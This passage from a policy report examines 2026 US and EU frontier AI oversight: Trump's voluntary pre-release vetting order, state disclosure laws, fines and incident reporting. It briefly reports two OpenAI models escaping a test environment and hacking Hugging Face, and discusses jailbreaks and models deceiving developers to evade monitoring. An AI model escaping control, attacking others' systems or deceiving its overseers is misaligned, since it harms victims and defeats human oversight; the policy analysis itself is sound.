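Officials negotiated the wording for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. The resulting draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of the companies' leaders. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way.

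David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had spoken to him shortly before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. It is less clear what Musk and Zuckerberg asked for. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Politico reported another explanation, that some chief executives couldn't attend.

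Trump also faced pressure from the other side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who wanted him to sign. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had written to the president days earlier to urge mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

Trump signed the executive order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. It differed little from the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full. The only substantive changes to Section 3 were that 90 days became 30 and that the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, replaced the director alone on the list of officials to consult. The draft already contained, word for word, the ban on reading the section as a licence requirement. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive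 order* was therefore wrong to describe the draft's 90 days as mandatory.

The shorter period addressed only one of Sacks's reported objections, that a review would slow companies down. It did not address the fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory. Opinion on the signed order split much as it had before. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

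Whether 30 days is enough depends partly on staffing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If the government received six evenly spaced models every 90 days and kept each for 90 days, its testers would have six under review at a time. If it kept each for 30 days, they would have two. The same team could then give each model three times as much attention for a third as long, which is the same total work. If the main constraint is a shortage of testers, the cut from 90 days to 30 therefore does less harm than it appears to. It still leaves less time for slow experiments and for fixing the problems testers find. Releases also tend to come in clusters, and a small team would have more trouble handling three models in one week under the shorter limit.

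### What briefed companies have described

The White House has kept the framework secret and resisted a lawsuit seeking its release. Officials went through the text on August 4 with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it, and who spoke to reporters anonymously.

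A few facts have better support. In the lawsuit, the government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. A White House official, also unnamed but speaking for the administration, confirmed that the document was finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

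Several unnamed people briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed rather than open-weight, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither of the last two terms has a clear definition. The NSA's classified threshold could still be quite precise, but a company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan around it. Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under George W. Bush, said that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Daily Signal).

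What counts as "state of the art" also changes as models improve. A model as good at hacking as Mythos was in April may be well behind the leading models by the following spring, yet it could do just as much damage to a hospital that hadn't fixed its software. If officials read the term strictly, they would review the first model to reach a dangerous level but might not review later ones. People familiar with the discussions expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

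Axios' unnamed sources also said the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees" would have limited access during the 30 days. Axios doesn't specify whose employees. Government staff seem more likely, because the order requires protection against insider risk when a developer gives the government access. Limiting access for the developer's own staff would be a much bigger demand, since companies use new models internally for weeks before release.

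Several administration officials would take part in the review, and no single office would run it, according to the same sources. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were jointly leading the work. NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said publicly in August, "We want access to all the models", but did not say which companies were participating, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

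The withheld records give some indication of how trusted partners are chosen. Twenty-eight are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. So the developer apparently proposes customers and officials approve them, which is one way to choose partners jointly. The messages don't show how often officials refused a name.

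The first message is from June 25, one day before OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than five weeks before officials finished the framework. The government was therefore already clearing partners for particular models while it was still writing the rules. The framework probably describes some existing practices as well as new procedures.

### A hypothetical model's path through the review

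Suppose a developer finishes training a closed model on day 0 and hopes to give it to outside partners on day 50. The developer's own tests suggest that the model is at least as good at breaking into computers as any model on sale.

On day 5 the developer asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model. The order allows developers to ask but sets no deadline for an answer. It's also unknown which office handles the request, what evidence the developer must send and whether an unfinished version qualifies for a ruling.

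Officials then have to measure the model against the classified benchmark. The order provides for access to covered models, but officials may need access to find out whether a model is covered. They could base their ruling on the developer's own test results, or they could test the model themselves. Nobody outside the process knows whether days spent on that testing would count towards the 30.

If the NSA answers yes on day 20, the developer may or may not see the assessment, and there is no public procedure for challenging it. The company can still decline to go further, and the order sets no penalty for declining. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House thinks a model is a national security risk.

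The developer agrees and hands over the model the same day. It might send a copy of the weights to a government facility, or let officials use the model on the company's secured servers. The reported talk of "storage" suggests a copy or a separate installation, but doesn't confirm either. A copy would let the government test without the developer watching, but would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from. It is also unclear whether officials get a version without safeguards, as CAISI often does under its own agreements, or only the version customers will use.

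The reviewers run their tests from day 20 to day 50. The order requires only a cyber benchmark, and officials have not published a list of any other tests. CAISI might examine the same model under its agreement with the developer, but how the two sets of results are combined is unknown.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak on day 35 that makes the model write working attacks. If the developer needs ten days to strengthen its filters and the testers need five to check the new version, the work finishes on day 50 with no time to spare. If the problem were found on day 40 instead, the developer would have to postpone the release, go ahead with a known weakness, or begin with fewer partners. No published rule determines who makes that choice, whether a substantially changed model needs a new ruling, or whether the 30 days can restart.

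During the same weeks, the developer sends its customer list to the National Cyber Director's office, which replies with the names it has cleared. The criteria for clearance are unknown. It is also unknown whether a rejected hospital or software company learns that officials considered it, or whether a foreign government could qualify.

On day 50, the first partners get the model and the period set by the order ends. GPT-5.6 became generally available 13 days after its limited release. If this model does the same, the public gets it on day 63, which is 43 days after the government got it. The order has no rules for those last 13 days. Officials might keep their access or lose it, and they might expect the developer to ask again before the public launch, as OpenAI in effect did with GPT-5.6. If partners discover a serious flaw on day 55, no public rule requires them to tell the reviewers.

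Some of these answers may be in the seven pages the companies have seen. But according to Mitchell's unnamed sources, some people at the August meeting felt officials had given little guidance on how the process would work. Others thought this was because the framework would change as the technology developed.

### Weighing the design

The administration has concentrated on hacking because Mythos, which prompted the order, posed a danger to computer systems. Two other reasons are that the NSA knows a great deal about such attacks and that hacking tests are relatively easy to score.

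A cyber benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which depends on things like its knowledge of virology and its ability to correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory. It is also weak evidence about loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, because that depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about five days. Officials could have inferred from a hacking score that the models were capable of this, but not that they would do it.

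The benchmark may still work fairly well for choosing which models to examine. As Mythos showed, hacking skill can come with general ability, so a model that passes a high cyber threshold is likely to be advanced in other respects. Reviewers could then test it for biological and other dangers. The reported definition, which refers more broadly to "national security risks", would allow this. But nobody has shown that reviewers do it, and a model with unusual skill in biology and mediocre skill in hacking could fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a continuing shift in the focus of federal policy, from whether AI systems behave as people intend to protection from attack.

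Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their finished form, according to the people who spoke to Axios. Their accounts include no reason for this, but there are good ones. A model can change a great deal in a month, as the two versions of Mythos Preview showed, so officials learn more about the model customers will use if they test the final version. Submitting later also shortens the time in which someone could steal an unreleased model from the government.

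By then, however, the developer has finished the expensive work and probably promised a release date. It can adjust filters quickly, but removing an ability that came from the main training could take far longer than the review. A late review also misses harm during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which came out of a developer's own testing. One remedy would be a short review when training ends and the full one near release. The order already allows developers to approach the government about "model(s) under development", so this wouldn't need new wording, but it would take more staff, and the order came with no new money.

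The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, which its developer can still fix or switch off. The order does not distinguish between the two. The framework introduced the exclusion and also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' sources.

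Three unnamed people confirmed the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, whose article *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) describes an administration trying to limit security risks without losing the AI race to China. Open models were also less capable than the best American closed ones. Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). A review could slow that adoption. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that a scheme for cooperating with developers before release "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

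Hoefer is surely right about Chinese developers, but that doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American developers that could take part, such as Nvidia. The argument from capability is better, although it may not hold for long. If open models stay several months behind closed ones, they will soon reach any level of hacking ability that triggers a review of a closed model, and nobody has to show them to the government. The exemption could also encourage a developer near the threshold to publish its model's weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought it could help Chinese open-source companies.

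Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the tests might reveal methods of attack. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons for classifying the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. That distinction seems sound, since a company could know where to send a model, how long a ruling takes and how to appeal without seeing the test questions.

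The joint choice of partners also has a reasonable purpose, because officials may know which utilities or banks most need an early warning. But Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that it lets officials favor some companies over others. They still thought the draft worth adopting, even with its 90 days, because they argued that the government would otherwise get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case. The customer lists and emailed clearances suggest that the order has made those dealings more regular, but outsiders still can't tell whether officials treat similar companies alike.

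Few changes to the design were publicly known by early December. According to Mitchell's sources, administration officials said at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, but they have not announced an extension. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. The accord that six companies signed in September did not change the government's review before release.

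## Requiring developers to disclose risks by law

A company can decline to take part in the American review of frontier models, and it can break a voluntary pledge without being fined. A disclosure law instead sets out which documents the largest developers must provide, to whom and by when. In December 2026, the European Union and California had such laws in force, and New York and Illinois had enacted laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The United States had no federal disclosure law, although it once had a federal reporting rule for about a year.

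### The federal rule of 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.) For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights and what their red-team tests had found.

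The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government collect information from companies. Wilfully refusing to provide it is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. Critics, many of them Republicans, argued that Congress had never meant the Act for this purpose.

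The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty without a vote in Congress. The order had given officials notice of large training runs before they began, and no American law has done so since.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely because the model is so capable. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

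The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before training ends, so the Commission can receive this notice while the model is still in training. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft, and keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

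The Act leaves open what a risk assessment should contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer should write a framework that explains how it manages risk in general, and a report on each model. The report must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The AI Office receives the report without the developer's redactions by the time the model goes on the European market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report. The developer publishes only a summary, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

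Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Four months is too short to judge how it will use this power. When it investigated the social network X under another EU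 law, it took two years from opening proceedings to issue a fine.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The legislature justified the law in its opening findings by saying that leading developers already routinely published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

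SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later training, so a developer that takes a model trained with 8×10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it with 3×10²⁵ more crosses the threshold. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

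A large developer has to produce three kinds of documents:

- A framework, published on its website, that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using models internally. The developer must then follow it.
- A transparency report for each new or substantially changed model, with summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. An existing system card will do if it contains this information.
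- A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model that made thousands of small frauds easier could do more than $1 billion of damage in total and still fall outside the definition.

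A smaller frontier developer has to provide only a basic transparency report, which covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and gives a government almost no information about danger. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model but has little to sell could fall below the revenue threshold and so avoid disclosing more. A smaller developer also faces no fine for failing to provide the basic report, because the penalties in all three states apply only to large developers.

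New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, copied most of California's definitions and duties. The requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the current code, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026).

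New York still goes further than California in some ways. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the statements and charge developers for its running costs. The office can also write rules that require more reports, so it could respond to a new danger without waiting for legislators. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

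Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as part of a national standard that the states are building. The thresholds are again the same. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 2027. From January 1, 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied with the law. The auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company, but its job is to check compliance, and a company with a weak framework could still comply fully.

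| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the fullest duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main documents | Notification, technical documentation; under the Code, a framework and model reports | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries | California's, plus a disclosure statement every two years | California's, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit report |
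| Main recipient | AI Office | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general for audits |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Developers may redact; internal-use summaries exempt from records requests | Similar to California | Similar to California; unredacted audits also exempt |
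| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

All three states also require incident reports, with different deadlines.

None of these laws gives an authority much time to react. The American transparency reports are due "before, or concurrently with" release, so a developer can publish one just as customers get the model. The internal-use summaries partly make up for this, because they cover models with no release date. But Anthropic used Mythos internally for only six weeks before announcing it. On a three-month schedule, a developer could start using a model, discover its dangers and release it between two summaries.

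### What California has received

Part of the California system is public. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect, and the system cards that the leading developers already wrote now also serve as reports required by the law.

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about whether a company had followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, Fortune reported. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about a broken promise, but now the attorney general could take it to court. However,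 an ambiguous framework gives a company a better defence than a clear one would.

The confidential part is much harder to assess. The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report, but the report only has to cover incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form. It doesn't have to include how many internal-use summaries arrived or how good they were. Developers also only have to summarize "any assessment" of the risk, so one that rarely assesses its internal models will have little to send, unless its framework commits it to doing more.

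### A worked example

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €2 billion has trained one model with 5×10²⁶ operations and plans to start selling access to it in Europe and across the United States on March 1, 2027.

In Europe, the model's training compute is 50 times the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training would pass that threshold, probably months before the release. If the developer has signed the Code, it must also have a framework in place and send the AI Office its model report by March 1.

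In the United States, the model is at five times the threshold, and the company's revenue of €2 billion is well above the $500 million in the revenue test. All three state laws therefore treat the company as a large frontier developer.

The developer must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois before it operates the model there. It must have published a framework for California and New York, and it must publish a transparency report by March 1. One report can serve all three states because they require nearly identical contents, although Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The developer must also give each state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments about every three months. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require the framework and an annual audit.

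If the developer published no transparency report, each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million together. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, that is about €2.6 million, or 0.13% of turnover. The maximum European fine for breaching the Act would be €60 million, about 23 times as much.

If training the model had taken 5×10²⁵ operations, EU law would cover it but none of the three states' laws would. If instead the company's turnover were €300 million, the largest EU fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of turnover (€9 million). The three states would require the company to provide the basic report but couldn't fine it for failing to do so.

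### How the fines compare with revenue

Anthropic took in about $128,000 a minute in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeated violation equals about 23 minutes.

Legislators in two of the states had considered larger fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before amendments reduced them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the larger fines would have been small for the largest companies, because $30 million is less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

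A fine also deters a company only if it expects to pay. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will notice a missing document, a maximum fine of $1 million costs it $500,000 on average, so it would gain by breaking the law whenever hiding a problem was worth more than that. In the earlier example of a new model that adds 10% to Anthropic's revenue, a 40-minute delay would cost about $500,000 in sales.

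The European maximum is much larger. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of average revenue for a company of any size. But the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which lowers the limit for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to its securities filing. If it had earned that amount in every quarter of 2025, the largest fine in 2026 would be $168 million, less than one day of its revenue a year later.

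Companies may still have good reasons to comply. A prosecution for hiding a catastrophic risk would probably alarm customers, investors and legislators, and so hurt the company far more than the fine. Each missing document can also be a separate violation. All three laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a false statement that reaches investors could lead to much larger claims under securities law. But these pressures work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those companies would probably have disclosed a good deal without the law.

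### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Companies have complained most often about cost. The documents themselves are probably not a heavy burden for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A compliance cost of $5 million a year, for example, would be 1% of revenue for a company at that threshold, and much less for the leading developers, who already write most of the documents. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audits. Their support is some evidence that the largest companies find the cost bearable, but it doesn't prove that the cost is low, since an established company may not mind a rule that costs its smaller rivals proportionately more.

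A more serious complaint is that the laws produce paperwork that reveals little about the risks. Developers still choose their own thresholds, run their own tests and write their own summaries. SB 53 also punishes companies for breaking their frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to make the frameworks even vaguer than those Stelling and colleagues scored. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which may help a little. The European Code helps more by specifying what a model report must contain.

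The disclosures still have some value. Employees, journalists and rival companies can compare a published framework with the developer's conduct, as the Midas Project did. The internal-use summaries give officials a reason to ask about models they might otherwise never have heard of. An expert who reads successive summaries can notice that a test has disappeared or that a risk has grown. But this requires an emergency-management office to have such experts, and none of the three laws sets a minimum number of expert staff.

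The number of operations used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of danger. Operations are easy to count, and a company knows early whether it will pass the threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only legislators can change them.

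Lawyers disagree about how far the rules conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice. The texts support the second view. Their definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk are almost word for word the same. Where the duties differ, a company can usually obey all three laws by following the strictest version everywhere, though with some duplicated work. The complaint about a patchwork would become stronger if New York's office used its power to require more reports, or if a dozen more states passed laws with different requirements.

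The information developers give to governments could also leak. A summary that explains how an unreleased model evaded its developer's controls would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services, and several agencies could hold a copy under these laws. The states ask for summaries rather than full assessments, require officials to limit access, and exempt the reports from public-records requests. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect security, public safety or trade secrets. These protections seem adequate for summaries if the agencies' computers are secure, which a statute can't guarantee.

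Drafting mistakes could weaken the protections. The New York State Senate's current text exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public disclosure, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a cautious developer might write less in its reports until somebody corrects the section number.

The same protections reduce what the public learns. If Illinois's authorities want more than the version of the audit report the company sent them, they must ask for it, and the law still lets the company redact what it shows them. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing rather than dangerous needs other powers to find out.

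### Attempts to override the state laws

Since early 2025, OpenAI has argued for one national standard. That March, it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In August, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 includes a narrower provision, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

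The Trump administration has tried to remove the state laws without waiting for a federal replacement. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December. The order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The task force began work in January 2026, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler names SB 53 as a possible target.

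An executive order can't cancel a state law; only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized can do that. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, took a less direct approach on July 1, 2026, when it asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating, is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

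These efforts can influence states even without a court ruling. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge decided the cases. But Colorado's original law regulated how companies use AI in decisions such as hiring, so the state's retreat is weak evidence of whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

In June 2026, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would impose disclosure duties on frontier developers and override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Like the state laws, it covers transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and it adds independent verification of developers'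 safety work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called these provisions the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the override was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good.

The two members then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says developers would register with a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements would address part of the complaint about vague paperwork.

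The *FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A large developer would have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both counted over three years. The spending test would cover some of the well-funded laboratories that the states' revenue test misses. The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by labelling its costs as safety work. The developer in the worked example would probably count as large and need an annual audit. It would fall short of the "very large" tier, which requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A licensed outside organization would continuously assess developers in that tier.

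The fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. If the developer in the example published its transparency report 30 days late, it could owe $30 million, compared with a combined $3 million for a first violation in all three states. But the bill lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold and apparently not lower it, which is an odd choice if developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of computing.

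In return, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

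The bill had made little visible progress by the autumn. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor. Some conservatives also want states to keep their powers. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called a federal override a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

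Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Trahan has already moved toward the states' position. On November 19 she proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. It isn't clear who would decide whether a state law met that test, or how. Illinois would require a framework and an audit from a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years, but the company would be too small for the same duties under the FRONTIER Act. Illinois is therefore stricter than the federal bill about who is covered, but less strict about fines. If courts compared each duty separately, they could keep the stricter parts of both laws, but companies would then face the mixture of state and federal rules that they wanted Congress to end.

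## Receiving reports of incidents and vulnerabilities

The documents that developers file under disclosure laws mostly describe what could go wrong with a model. From incident reports, authorities learn that a model has already caused serious harm, come close to it or escaped its intended limits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These cases were the first real trial of the new reporting rules, and California officials concluded that the most serious one did not have to be reported.

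### What a useful report contains

An authority that receives a report first needs to know whether anyone is still in danger. That depends on which model was involved, whether it is still running, what it did and to whom. Technical traces, such as the accounts and internet addresses the model used, are also useful, because a victim may have found the same ones in its own records. To prevent a repeat, officials need to know the cause, when the first warning signs appeared and how staff responded.

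The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report an incident's dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the developer's response, the underlying cause, and related patterns such as near misses. A developer rarely knows all this in the first few days, so the Code asks for reports in stages: a first report within days, updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

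An incident report in California need only include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could provide all four without naming anyone who needs a warning.

### Definitions and deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code turns this into deadlines for the first report, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

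- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach leads to one of the harms listed in the Act.

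The California Legislature gave developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
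- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

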